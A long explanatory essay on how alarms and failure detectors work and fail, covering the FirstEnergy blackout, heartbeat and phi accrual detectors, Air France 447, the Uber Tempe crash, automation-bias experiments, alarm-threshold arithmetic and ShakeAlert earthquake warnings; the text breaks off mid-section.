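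Working alarms would have given the operators time, but might not have been enough to prevent the blackout. FirstEnergy had no automatic scheme for disconnecting customers to reduce load, and its operators had never trained in a simulator for an emergency like this. Their failure to act earlier looks like an omission error, but that doesn't explain why they still didn't start disconnecting customers by hand after they realised the network was in trouble.

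### How a heartbeat works

In its simplest form, a heartbeat has three steps.

1. The program sends a short message, the beat, at a fixed interval, for example every 10 seconds.
2. A separate monitor receives the beat and restarts a countdown, for example of 30 seconds.
3. If the countdown reaches zero before another beat arrives, the monitor tells the operator that the program may have failed.

With these numbers, and ignoring the time a beat takes to travel, the monitor detects a crash after 20 to 30 seconds. Detection takes the full 30 seconds if the program crashes just after sending a beat, but only about 20 if it crashes just before the next beat is due, because 10 of the 30 seconds have already passed.

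A 15-second limit would cut the delay to between 5 and 15 seconds, but a single lost beat would then make the monitor flag a healthy program as possibly failed. If the network randomly loses one beat in 100, that would happen about every 17 minutes. With the 30-second limit, a false warning requires at least two lost beats in a row, which happens about once in 28 hours at the same loss rate. Operators who get several false warnings an hour about the monitoring will soon stop looking into them.

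The monitor can also fail. Engineers can have two monitors check each other, or put a light on the operator's desk that stays green only while heartbeat signals arrive. But adding monitors never quite removes the problem, because a person still has to notice when the last one in the chain stops.

### Why a slow program can look dead

If there is no maximum to how long a message may take, no time limit can rule out false suspicions. Suppose the monitor has received nothing for 30 seconds. The program may have crashed, or it may have sent a heartbeat that will arrive a second later. The monitor has the same evidence in both cases, and this would still be true after a minute or an hour.

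Tushar Chandra and Sam Toueg built a theory on this difficulty in *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems* (1996). They described a failure detector by two properties. Completeness means that it eventually suspects every program that has crashed, and accuracy restricts how often it suspects programs that are still working. It is easy to achieve completeness alone by always suspecting every program, or accuracy alone by never suspecting any. But in a system with no limits on delay, no detector can guarantee both perfectly.

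Chandra and Toueg proved that a group of computers can reach agreement even if their detectors keep making mistakes. This works as long as most of the computers keep working, the detectors eventually suspect every computer that crashes, and they eventually stop suspecting at least one working computer. Chandra and Toueg also showed how a detector can improve. Whenever it receives a beat from a program it had suspected, it withdraws the suspicion and lengthens that program's time limit. If delays have a maximum, even an unknown one, the limit eventually exceeds it and the false suspicions stop. The longer limit also means the detector takes longer to notice a real crash.

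The alarm program in FirstEnergy's control room had stopped permanently. The screens still worked but sometimes took 59 seconds to refresh, and at those times they would have failed a 30-second test. Restarting them would have deprived the operators of information they needed, so a monitor that reports only whether a system is working or failed can lead people to take the wrong action.

Naohiro Hayashibara and colleagues designed an alternative in *The φ Accrual Failure Detector* (2004). Their detector gives a number, φ (phi), that rises the longer a beat is overdue. It keeps a record of the recent gaps between beats and uses their average and spread to calculate

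*φ = −log₁₀(probability that a working program would stay silent this long)*

A φ of 1 means that one gap in ten would last at least as long as the current silence even if nothing was wrong. A φ of 2 means one in 100, and a φ of 3 means one in 1,000. Suppose beats arrive every 10 seconds on average and the gaps follow a bell curve. After 13 seconds of silence, φ is 2.9 on a steady connection with a standard deviation of 1 second, but only 0.8 on an erratic one with a standard deviation of 3 seconds.

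Different actions can then have different thresholds. An amber light might come on at 2, a call to the support staff might follow at 6, and an automatic switch to a backup might happen only at 8, because a mistaken switch does more harm.

However, φ is not the probability that the program has failed. At one beat every 10 seconds there are 8,640 gaps a day, and φ will exceed a threshold of 3 by chance in about nine of them. If the program crashes once a year, nearly every warning at that level will be false. Raising the threshold to 6 reduces false warnings to about one every four months, and on the steadier connection it delays detection by less than two seconds. Real networks have more very long delays than a bell curve predicts, so the true rate of false warnings would be higher.

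### A beating program that detects nothing

A heartbeat confirms only that the component sending it is working. FirstEnergy's diagnostics at 15:08 were similarly limited, showing that the alarm program was running but not that it was stuck. A heartbeat from the server, or from a separate part of the alarm program, could have continued long after the program got stuck at 14:14.

A better design would have sent a heartbeat each time the alarm program finished a round of its work. An infinite loop would then have stopped the heartbeats, and with an alert after 30 seconds without one, the operators could have known before 14:15 that the program had failed. They would have had 50 minutes to arrange another way of watching the network before the first major line failed. But the heartbeats would also continue if the program finished every round and got the wrong answer. For example, if somebody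 entered the wrong address, the program might read an empty list of switches and correctly report that nothing on the list had changed.

Test alarms can catch that kind of fault. A substation sends an artificial event, such as the opening of a switch that exists only for the test, through the same communications link, database, alarm program and display as a real one. If the matching alarm does not appear within a set time, a separate channel alerts the operator. A test every 15 minutes would reveal a lasting failure within about 15 minutes, so FirstEnergy would have discovered the stall by about 14:30.

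The test checks only the parts of the alarm chain that its signal passes through. A simulated signal that enters the software after the sensor cannot reveal a stuck gauge like the one at Buncefield. If a computer checks that the alarm has arrived, the test will miss a muted loudspeaker or a window hidden behind others. Requiring operators to acknowledge each test would catch those faults, but a test every 15 minutes would interrupt them 96 times a day, and they might start dismissing alarms without reading them. A reasonable compromise is to let software check most of the tests and have an operator confirm one at the start of each shift and after every restart.

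### The grid standard TOP-010-1(i)

The North American grid now has a rule about alarm failures. NERC's *Concept White Paper* (2011) recounts that NERC responded to the blackout report by forming a task force on operators' real-time tools. The task force's recommendations led to the standard TOP-010-1, which NERC's board adopted in May 2016, almost 13 years after the blackout.

The standard, NERC's *Real-time Reliability Monitoring and Analysis Capabilities*, requires companies that operate transmission lines and those that balance supply with demand to set criteria for the quality of their real-time data and to show that quality to the operator. NERC's *Technical Rationale for Reliability Standard TOP-010-1(i)* (2020), which explains the current edition, suggests flags or colours for values that are out of range, too old, entered by hand or otherwise suspect. A flag for old data would have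 marked the flat lines on FirstEnergy's charts, but it might not catch a stuck gauge.

Transmission operators must also show the quality of the analysis they use, including whether a state estimator has found a good solution. This addresses one of MISO's two problems in 2003. To prevent the other, a company would need to show when the analysis last ran.

The fourth requirement directly addresses FirstEnergy's failure. Each company must have an alarm process monitor that notifies its system operators, the people who run the grid, when the alarm processor fails. FirstEnergy's automatic pages did not reach its operators. NERC gives heartbeat and watchdog monitors as examples; a watchdog is a timer that raises an alarm unless a program keeps resetting it.

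An earlier draft called for an "independent" monitor. The drafters removed the word for clarity, and NERC explains that the monitor may be a separate system or an application inside the existing one, as long as it does not fail at the same time as the alarm processor. The change makes sense, because a separate computer is no help if it shares the component that fails. A program on the same computer can be enough if it keeps running. FirstEnergy's main server kept running for 27 minutes after the alarms stalled, so a monitor on that server could have reported the problem. It would have needed its own route to the operators, because a notice sent through the alarm program would have joined the queue of unprocessed events.

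Under the standard, lacking a monitor is a severe violation, and having one that fails to give notice is a high violation, the next level down. But the standard sets no deadline for the notice and does not require test alarms. A company may offer system specifications as evidence that it complies. If its monitor checks only that the alarm program is running, the company may not discover this weakness until the program stalls.

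TOP-010-1(i) took effect in the United States in April 2018, and TOP-010-1 has been mandatory in British Columbia since 1 October 2020. NERC has written the same duty into a standard for reliability coordinators, the role MISO had in 2003. These rules cover alarm software, but AI agents operating a grid would also need to warn of their own limits.

### Air France 447: a warning that stopped by design

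Designers who mark data as invalid still have to decide what an alarm that depends on that data should do. On 1 June 2009 Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, stalled over the Atlantic and crashed, killing all 228 people on board. According to the final report (2012) of the BEA, France's air accident investigation authority, ice crystals blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilot at the controls pulled the nose up until the wings stalled. The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, then stopped while the aircraft was still stalled. The measured speed had fallen below 60 knots, so the aircraft's computers rejected the readings from the sensors that measure the angle of the oncoming air. The designers had included this rule to prevent false warnings, since those sensors need enough airflow to work properly.

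When the pilot later pushed the nose down, as he needed to do to recover, the readings became valid again and the warning came back. The warning was silent in the deepest part of the stall and sounded when he began to recover. Its silence can't explain the accident alone, because the crew had not responded effectively to the first 54 seconds of warning. The BEA still recommended that the European regulator review how stall warnings work at very low measured speeds. Unlike FirstEnergy's alarms, which stopped because of a fault, this warning worked as designed. A separate message that the stall warning was unavailable would have given the pilots reason not to take its silence as a sign of safety, although they would have had to take in that message among many other warnings.

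## Experiments on people who rely on automated warnings

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety driver sat at the wheel to watch the road and take over in an emergency. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car's sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software did not alert the driver until 0.2 seconds before it.

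| Seconds before impact | Software | Driver |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Has not yet detected the woman | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects her and classifies her as a vehicle outside the car's path | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | Switches between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle" and predicts no collision | Still looking down |
| 1.5 | Detects an unknown object partly in the lane and plans to steer around it | Still looking down |
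| 1.2 | Predicts a collision and starts a one-second delay | Still looking down |
| About 1 | Delay continues | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds the alert and plans to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | | Turns the steering wheel |

For most of that time the software did not predict a collision. Whenever it reclassified the woman, it discarded her earlier positions. Without them it could not detect that she was moving steadily across the road, so it predicted that she would stay where she was or travel along the next lane. Its designers had not allowed for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk, although Uber trained its drivers to expect them.

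The one-second delay came from action suppression, a rule Uber had adopted because a false alarm could make the car brake or swerve violently. During the delay, the software checked whether the hazard was real without alerting the driver. Removing the delay alone would have helped little, because the driver looked up at about that time and still could not avoid the crash. The software had already lost 4.4 seconds by failing to predict the woman's path.

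The car also had Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking. Uber switched them off during automated driving because the two sets of radar could interfere with each other and the braking system had no way to prioritize competing commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations of the woman's movement. The warning would have sounded 2.5 seconds before impact, and automatic braking alone would have avoided the collision in 17 of the variations. The simulations assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

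The driver was streaming a video on her phone throughout the trip and spent about a third of the time looking down. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause and Uber's poor supervision of its drivers as a contributing factor. The agency calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond.

About 19 minutes before the crash, the software sounded an alert that it was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. She may already have been looking at the road, so this one event proves little. But it fits a pattern that psychologists had studied for years, in which people who respond well to an aid's alerts can still miss events that the aid does not signal.

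### Events that the aid does not announce

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured these omission errors in an experiment published in 1999. Eighty students played a simple flight simulation, half of them with an automated aid. According to Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA, the students used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching a map and four gauges. They had to press a button when their aircraft passed a marked point or a gauge entered its red zone. There were 100 such events in just over an hour.

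The aid announced events and recommended a response, but it did not announce six of them. The students knew that the aid could make mistakes and that the map and gauges were always right. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these six events, and students without it missed 0.18. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reports these results as miss rates of 41 per cent and 3 per cent.

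Six other prompts were wrong. Students followed 3.92 of these on average, although the gauges or map contradicted the prompts. Psychologists call acting on an aid's wrong recommendation a commission error.

Even so, the aid improved the overall score. Students who had it responded correctly to an average of 88.67 of the 100 events, compared with 83.68 for those without it. They got about 11 more right on the 88 events that the aid handled properly and about six fewer right on the 12 that it got wrong. On these figures, the aid would do more harm than good if an error it caused were about twice as harmful as an error it prevented. An average score can therefore make an aid look safe even when its few failures happen during the most dangerous events.

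Too much faith in the aid does not fully explain the omissions. The students later estimated that it had announced 81 per cent of events, when the true figure was 94, yet many had relied on it to do the monitoring. Students who felt more strongly that the aid let them offload responsibility made more errors of both kinds. This correlation can't show which came first, but it suggests that warning people about an aid's reliability may do little if they still see monitoring as the aid's job.

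Skitka tried several remedies in a second experiment with 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. They missed an average of 1.85 of six unannounced events. Adding a second person, training students about automation errors, and putting the word "Verify" beside each of the aid's instructions made no significant difference to omissions. The training did reduce commission errors, from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six.

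The "Verify" prompt appeared only when the aid gave an instruction, so it was absent when the aid was silent and had little chance of preventing omissions. A better reminder would respond to what the operator is doing. After the Tempe crash, Uber installed a camera system that sounds a chime and sends a report to a supervisor when a driver looks away from the road for several seconds. A three-second limit would have triggered the chime about three seconds before the impact and at least seven times in the preceding three minutes.

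Uber also put a second person back in each car, a role it had removed about five months before the crash. The NTSB considered the removal a loss of protection. Skitka's result is a reason not to expect too much from a second person, though it does not show that one is useless. A partner with no other task might catch more, since Skitka's co-pilots had multiplication problems to solve as well as a screen to watch, and Uber's second operators had notes to take.

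### The hardest task with the least practice

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, had explained much earlier why better automation can make an operator's job harder. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), she argued that designers automate the tasks they understand and leave the rest to people. The operator must then check that the automation is working and take over when it is not.

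Taking over from a computer requires skills that fade without use. An experienced operator can move a process smoothly to a new setting, but after months of watching a computer do the work, the same operator may overshoot and have to correct, as a beginner does. The operator also lacks recent knowledge of the plant. Bainbridge noted that manual operators would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who takes over in an emergency doesn't have that time, and the process is probably behaving strangely.

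Checking the automation is no easier. Experiments on vigilance showed that even highly motivated people can't keep watching for rare events for more than about half an hour. An alarm can be used instead, but then somebody has to notice if it stops working. Requiring the operator to write down readings doesn't solve the problem, because people can copy numbers without taking them in. Bainbridge suggested that some systems might need "alarms on alarms", and North American grid companies had to install them after the 2003 blackout.

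She also pointed out that automatic control can hide a developing fault. Suppose a pipe starts leaking and a controller opens a valve further to keep the pressure steady. The pressure gauge reads normal until the valve is fully open, and then the pressure falls. An alarm on the valve's unusual position could warn the operator while the valve can still open further.

To counter operators' loss of skill, Bainbridge proposed a short period of manual control in each shift, or simulator practice where that is impractical. Operators of the most reliable systems may need the most training, because they get the least practice at work. She advised against creating extra computer failures to keep operators alert, since they would stop trusting the system.

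Later researchers tested the idea that more automation improves normal work but makes failures worse. They call it the lumberjack effect, after the saying that taller trees fall harder. *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, 2020) defends a meta-analysis of 18 experiments that Linda Onnasch and colleagues published in 2014. The meta-analysis ranked the systems in each experiment by how much of the work they automated. On a scale from −1 to 1, the correlation between automation and performance averaged 0.51 in normal operation and −0.34 after the automation broke down and people had to work manually.

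The pattern was stronger, with correlations of 0.68 and −0.90, in six experiments that compared aids that only supplied or interpreted information with aids that also chose an action. One explanation is that people who still have to choose an action keep track of the situation and so find it easier to take over. These figures come from rankings and a few experiments, so they do not show how much performance changes.

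Most of the participants were students, and only three of the 18 experiments used experts. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested licensed nuclear crews in a full power plant simulator. Contrary to predictions, the crews' awareness of the situation improved with more automation, and their handling of failures did not get significantly worse.

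Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment had tested the wrong failure. A valve in the simulated plant failed, but the automated system that guided the crews through their procedures kept working, and a good aid should help in that situation. The lumberjack effect concerns what happens when the aid itself stops or gives wrong guidance. They also questioned the measure of awareness, which relied on asking operators which plant variables were important rather than what their current values were. There may also have been too few crews to detect a difference.

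That reply is persuasive about the nuclear experiment, but it does not make up for the lack of professionals in the others. Wickens and colleagues accept that it is unknown how large the effect is in real workplaces. Pilots have at least made commission errors. In simulated flights that Aviation Today describes, nearly all the pilots shut down an engine after a false fire message, although they had five other indicators to check. On a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said that such a message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

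### Why most alarms can be false

Making an aid more sensitive can reduce omissions, because the aid misses fewer events. But it also causes more false alarms, which can far outnumber real ones when danger is rare.

Suppose that a dangerous event occurs in 1 of every 1,000 cases. An alarm system detects 99 per cent of these events and gives a false alarm in 5 per cent of the other cases. In 100,000 cases, the results would be:

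| | Dangerous event | No dangerous event | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 99 | 4,995 | 5,094 |
| No alarm | 1 | 94,905 | 94,906 |

Only 99 of the 5,094 alarms are real, or about 2 per cent. The system has a high detection rate and a fairly low false-alarm rate, but it has 999 safe cases to get wrong for every dangerous one. The general formula is

*chance that an alarm is real = (b × d) / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)*

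where *b* is the base rate (the share of cases that are dangerous), *d* is the detection rate and *f* is the false-alarm rate.

Detecting every event would raise the share of alarms that are real only from 1.94 to 1.96 per cent. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 5 to 0.5 per cent would raise it to about 17 per cent. The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1 per cent for half the alarms to be real.

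Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997) showed in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* that most collision warnings in cars will be false, even with good sensors, because collisions are so rare. Drivers dislike false warnings.

Operators learn about an alarm system from experience. In this example, there is about a two-in-three chance that the first 20 alarms will all be false. An operator could reasonably conclude that the alarms are rarely right, but one who starts to ignore them may not have considered how much harm one real event could do.

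### The alert threshold

Whether an alarm that is right 2 per cent of the time is worth having depends on how much harm false alarms and misses do. Let *p* be the probability of danger in a particular case, given the evidence so far, *F* the harm from a false alarm, and *M* the harm from a miss. We assume for now that the operator always responds in time, and that a correct alarm, or staying silent when there is no danger, does no harm.

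If the system gives an alarm, it makes a mistake only when there is no danger, so the expected cost is *(1 − p) × F*. If it stays silent, it makes a mistake only when there is danger, so the expected cost is *p × M*. An alarm is the cheaper choice when

*(1 − p) × F < p × M*

Adding *p × F* to both sides gives *F < p × (F + M)*, and therefore

*alert when p > F / (F + M)*

If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the system should alert whenever the probability of danger exceeds 1 per cent. The alarm in the earlier example would then be worth having, even though 98 per cent of its warnings are false. If a miss is only nine times as bad, the threshold is 10 per cent and the alarm does more harm than good.

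Each response should have its own threshold. Uber's rule delayed both the emergency response and the alert, but a needless chime does much less harm than needless hard braking, which can cause a rear-end crash. Suppose, for illustration, that a miss does 1,000 units of harm, a needless emergency stop 100 and a needless chime 1. The car should then brake hard when the probability of a collision exceeds about 9 per cent, but sound the chime at 0.1 per cent. A designer worried about false braking could delay the brakes and still alert the driver immediately.

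In Tempe, a lower threshold would have helped only if the software had assigned some probability to a collision more than 1.5 seconds before it happened. The software kept changing its classification of an object on the road ahead. If it had treated these changes as a sign of uncertainty, it could have alerted the driver two or three seconds before the impact. It might also have sounded many false alarms on other trips, and the NTSB's data on one crash can't show how many. Uber later removed the one-second delay and reported no increase in false alarms, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 miles an hour.

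The formula also assumes that the operator responds to every alarm. If the operator responds with probability *r*, a correct alarm prevents only that share of the harm, and the rule becomes

*alert when p > F / (F + r × M)*

If a miss does 99 times as much harm as a false alarm, the warning threshold is 1 per cent when operators always respond, about 2 per cent when they respond half the time, and about 9 per cent when they respond one time in ten. A designer who ignores the response rate may set a threshold that looks cautious but produces so many false alarms that operators miss the real ones. The estimated harm from a false alarm should therefore include its effect on how people respond to the next alarm.

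Waiting for more evidence can reduce both kinds of mistake, but it uses up time that the operator may need.

### Acting on alarms and relying on silence

*Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, by Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler, distinguishes two ways operators respond to an alarm system. Compliance is the tendency to act when an alert calls for it, and reliance is the tendency not to act as long as there is no alert. An operator who does one well may not do the other well. The safety driver in Tempe complied with the signal that the software was disengaging, and before the crash she relied on the absence of an alert.

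A perfectly rational operator would base compliance on how often alarms are real and reliance on how often silence is safe. In the example with 100,000 cases, an alarm is real 2 per cent of the time, while there is danger during only one in about 95,000 silences. So it would make sense to be sceptical of the alarms and trust the silence completely, provided the monitor is working.

On this reasoning, false alarms should reduce compliance, and misses should reduce reliance. *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) tested this prediction with students who performed a tracking task while an imperfect aid helped them monitor a system. Misses reduced only reliance, but false alarms reduced both. Students who had seen many false alarms responded less to the aid's warnings and also trusted its silence less, although false alarms are no evidence that an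 aid misses things.

Other experiments have given different results. When people flew simulated drones with an unreliable aid, false alarms were associated with poorer handling of system failures, and misses with poorer performance on other tasks, and these effects were largely separate. A simulated baggage-screening experiment found no general difference in harm between false alarms and misses. The evidence for the main effects is stronger than the evidence that false alarms always do wider damage than misses.

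The drone result also shows a drawback of relying less on an aid. An operator who no longer trusts that silence means all is well has to keep checking the gauges, which leaves less attention for everything else. This checking is necessary if the aid has failed, but it wastes much of the effort the aid was supposed to save if the aid is working. Ideally, operators would check more when there is specific evidence of a problem with the monitor, such as a missed heartbeat signal or an unusually long gap between routine alarms.

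Designers often prefer false alarms to misses because a needless warning is the safer mistake in a single case, provided the operator responds. But Dixon and colleagues' result suggests that over many cases this choice can weaken the operator's response to real alarms and increase their workload.

### Graded alarms

An ordinary alarm is either on or off, so strong and weak evidence of danger look the same to the operator. A graded alarm has two or more levels, such as an amber caution for possible danger and a red warning for probable danger. It uses the same sensors and evidence but shows the operator more of what the system has calculated.

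Extending the example shows the benefit. Suppose that 70 of the 99 detected events produce a red warning and 29 an amber one, and that 100 of the false alarms are red and 4,895 are amber.

| | Real | False | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 70 | 100 | 41% |
| Amber | 29 | 4,895 | 0.6% |
| Both together | 99 | 4,995 | 2% |

An operator could stop other work for a red warning, which would be real about two times in five, and briefly check an amber one when time allows. With a single alarm, the operator would have to treat all 5,094 warnings alike.

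Operators may ignore amber warnings altogether, with some reason, since only about one in 170 is real. But they would then miss 29 of the 100 dangerous events, while the system itself would have missed only one. A graded alarm works best if the amber level calls for something easy, such as a glance at one gauge, and if the system raises the level as evidence builds up.

Experiments differ on how much graded warnings help. Student pilots who had to watch for nearby aircraft while doing a tracking task did no better with a three-level alert than with a two-level one. In another two-task experiment, graded alarms increased trust and compliance and improved performance on both tasks. The advantage probably depends on whether people have other work to do and whether they can easily check a doubtful warning. An operator with nothing else to do can investigate every alarm, so the grades make little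 difference. The wording of each level can also affect how people respond.

In Tempe, a graded alert could have used a soft chime for an object that the software could not classify and a loud alarm for a predicted collision. The driver's only task on hearing the chime would have been to look up. The chime would have been useful even if most of the objects turned out to be harmless, as long as it did not sound so often that drivers stopped looking.

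### AI aids and people who use them at work

Research on newer aids includes more professionals, but much of it tests how people respond to wrong advice rather than to missing warnings. Radiologists at every level of experience read mammograms less accurately when a decision aid gave them wrong suggestions, though the less experienced were more likely to follow the suggestions. Professional training therefore only partly protects against commission errors, in which people act on wrong advice.

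The naval game that Parakh and Feigh ran in 2026 can't measure omission errors either, because its AI advisers were never silent when a player expected to hear from them.

Cars offer a closer comparison with the older experiments, because a driver who supervises partial automation has to notice when it fails to react. The meta-analysis *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes earlier findings as mixed. Some studies found that drivers looked away from the road much more often when the automation was on, but others did not. Studies also differed on whether automation changed drivers' mental workload compared with manual driving. The NTSB found that ordinary drivers' inattention and overreliance on automation had contributed to crashes in Florida in 2016 and California in January 2018.

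Omission errors are hard to measure realistically because the events have to be rare. Skitka's students had to respond to something every 40 seconds on average, and the aid failed to announce six events in about an hour. Uber's test cars had travelled the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the crash, and the safety driver had completed it 73 times with the software in control. People are worse at detecting failures when automation seldom fails, so a short experiment with frequent failures may underestimate the problem. If one case in 1,000 involved a dangerous event, a radiologist would have to read about 20,000 scans to encounter 20 such events.

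## Early earthquake warnings sent on incomplete data

The US Geological Survey (USGS), a federal science agency, works with several universities to run ShakeAlert, the earthquake early warning system for California, Oregon and Washington. ShakeAlert has to warn people before anyone can know how large an earthquake will become. If it waited until the size was certain, many alerts would arrive after the shaking.

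An earthquake sends out P-waves, which travel at about 6 kilometres a second and seldom cause damage, and S-waves, which travel at about 3.5 kilometres a second and usually carry the strong shaking. Sensors near the source pick up the P-waves, and an electronic alert can then overtake the S-waves. In a city 50 kilometres away, the S-waves arrive after about 14 seconds. If the sensors and software take four seconds to detect the earthquake and transmission takes another five, people in the city get about five seconds' warning. In *ShakeAlert Version 3, Expected Performance in Large Earthquakes*, McGuire, Ulberg and colleagues (2025) expect people to need 5 to 15 seconds to drop to the floor, take cover and hold on.

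### How the estimate forms and changes

According to USGS's *ShakeAlert System Algorithms*, three programs estimate the size of the earthquake. EPIC is usually the fastest. It needs P-waves at four or more stations, including 40 per cent of those nearby, and can start with half a second of data from each. It estimates the magnitude from how far the ground moves, but it uses only about four seconds of data per station, which is too little to show how far a large earthquake will grow.

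FinDer compares the pattern of shaking across the stations with stored patterns for ruptures of different lengths, so its estimate can rise as the fault keeps breaking. GFAST-PGD uses satellite positioning to measure ground movement and contributes only at magnitude 7 and above. ShakeAlert combines the results, giving EPIC more weight for smaller earthquakes and FinDer more for larger ones. It then predicts the shaking at each place and publishes an update whenever its estimate of the magnitude changes by 0.1 or its estimate of the location changes by 0.01 degrees.

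An earlier version relied too heavily on EPIC. When a magnitude 7.1 earthquake struck Ridgecrest, California, in 2019, the magnitude estimate could not have reached 7.1 even if every data link had worked, according to McGuire and colleagues. A usable warning could have reached only 25 to 30 per cent of the places with strong shaking and none of those with very strong shaking. The current version, which went live in March 2024, tracks a growing earthquake better.

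First estimates are still often wrong. When a magnitude 7.0 earthquake struck off Cape Mendocino in northern California on 5 December 2024, ShakeAlert's first estimate, 15 seconds after it began, was magnitude 5.6. Even so, phones received about five million alerts, *ShakeAlert Earthquake Early Warning System performance* (Lux, Saunders and colleagues, 2026) reports. The longest possible warning before potentially damaging shaking ranged from 5 to 55 seconds, depending on where people were.

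An estimate can also start far too high. In August 2026 the Institute of Care-life, a laboratory in Chengdu, China, warned the public of a magnitude 7.7 earthquake five seconds after the ground began to move. Global Times' *False alarm* (2026) reports that the institute's estimate fell to 6.4 a second later and to 3.7 a second after that. The true magnitude was 4.7, and a magnitude 7.7 earthquake releases about 30,000 times as much energy. Waiting for two more seconds of data would have prevented the false alarm, but in a real magnitude 7.7 earthquake it would have given people near the fault two seconds less warning.

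### Who receives an alert

Magnitude describes the size of the whole earthquake, while intensity describes how strongly the ground shakes at one place. USGS sets minimum values of both for public alerts, and each distributor chooses its own thresholds at or above those minimums.

| Alert | Minimum magnitude | Minimum expected intensity |
|---|---|---|
| Wireless Emergency Alert, a government message to phones | 5.0 | 4 (light) |
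| MyShake, a phone app | 4.5 | 3 (weak) |
| Android phones, silent notice | 4.5 | 3 (weak) |
| Android phones, loud alarm | 4.5 | 5 (moderate) |

An early estimate can exceed these thresholds even when the earthquake itself does not. For an earthquake off Eureka, California, in July 2025, USGS's *Post-ShakeAlert Message Summary* (2025) lists an estimated magnitude of 5.3 after 16 seconds and 4.5 after 40 seconds. The official catalogue gives a magnitude of 4.3, which is too low for any of the alerts in the table.

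McGuire and colleagues found that the USGS could raise the magnitude threshold to about 5.5 without making warnings worse in large earthquakes. Raising the intensity threshold from 4 to 5 would do more harm, because warning times drop sharply between those levels.

Some organisations connect machines directly to ShakeAlert. BART, the San Francisco Bay Area's rail system, automatically sends its trains a speed restriction, and BART's *October 16* (2025) notes that this removes the time a person would take to respond. Utilities can close pipeline valves to prevent surges and spills, according to USGS's *ShakeAlert*. *Access ShakeAlert Earthquake Early Warning Messages for Automated Action*, from SDAO, an association of local service districts in Oregon, says such users must tolerate false, missed and late alerts, and their automatic actions must not be able to cause injury, damage or loss.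 Slowing a train meets that last condition more easily than an emergency stop, which could throw passengers to the floor.

### What certainty costs in warning time

Minson, Meier and colleagues (2018), in *The limits of earthquake early warning*, calculated how much warning people could get if sensors, computers and phones caused no delay. Even then, warning time would be limited, because strong shaking at a distance requires a large earthquake or one that has spread close by, and nobody can tell at the start whether that will happen.

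The example is a magnitude 8 earthquake that starts off the coast of northern California and spreads south towards San Francisco. The table gives shaking as a percentage of the acceleration due to gravity. The warning time runs until shaking of the chosen strength arrives.

| Expected shaking that triggers the alert | Time into the earthquake | Magnitude so far | Warning in San Francisco |
|---|---|---|---|
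| 2% (light) | 20 seconds | 7.0 | 48 seconds |
| 5% | 38 seconds | 7.4 | 33 seconds |
| 10% | 54 seconds | 7.6 | 19 seconds |
| 20% (very strong) | 67 seconds | 7.7 | 8 seconds |

Somebody who acts at 2 per cent gets 40 seconds more warning than somebody who waits for 20 per cent, but will often act unnecessarily. Most earthquakes that reach magnitude 7.0 stop before they reach 8.

Predictions of shaking would be uncertain even if the final magnitude were known, because actual shaking commonly differs from the prediction by a factor of two. Minson, Baltay and colleagues (2019), in *The Limits of Earthquake Early Warning Accuracy and Best Alerting Strategy*, studied the effect of this variability by simulating ten million earthquakes. They assumed that the warning system instantly has each earthquake's final size and extent, and that the user suffers damage when shaking exceeds 20 per cent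 of gravity. The user can choose to be alerted only when damage is likely, or even when the chance of it is low.

Their formula for the benefit to the user simplifies to

*share of losses avoided = c − a / r*

where *c* is the share of damaging earthquakes that trigger an alert, *a* is the number of alerts, true and false, per damaging earthquake, and *r* is the cost of the damage divided by the cost of acting. The last three columns of the table apply the formula to their results.

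| Chance of damage required | Damaging earthquakes caught | Alerts that are false | Losses avoided, *r* = 2 | *r* = 5 | *r* = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2% | 6% | 1% | 2% | 2% |
| 50% | 28% | 31% | 8% | 20% | 28% |
| 10% | 73% | 70% | −49% | 24% | 71% |

Getting under a desk takes almost no effort and may prevent a serious injury, so Minson and colleagues advise people to accept many false alerts. At *r* = 100, a user who acts on a 5 per cent chance avoids 80 per cent of the losses, although 79 per cent of the alerts are false. But an emergency shutdown of a nuclear reactor costs more than $250 million, so early warning may not be worth using there.

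They also expected that users with little tolerance for false alerts would do best with a threshold well below the level of shaking that causes damage. But for users whose damage would cost only twice as much as acting, their formula gives a threshold of about a 50 per cent chance of damaging shaking, which is the same as waiting until the expected shaking reaches the damaging level.

Combining the two analyses gives a rough idea of how much later an alert arrives when a user requires more certainty. In the San Francisco scenario, a user who wants an alert at a 10 per cent chance of damage would get it between 38 and 54 seconds into the earthquake. One who requires a 50 per cent chance would get it at 67 seconds, eight seconds before damaging shaking arrived. One who requires 90 per cent would still be waiting at 96 seconds, about 20 seconds after that shaking arrived.

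### How many observations a report needs

The same trade-off appears wherever evidence accumulates over time. Suppose the odds of a dangerous event are 1 to 1,000 before any evidence arrives, and each observation that points to danger doubles them. The number of observations needed is

*n = log₂(target odds / starting odds)*

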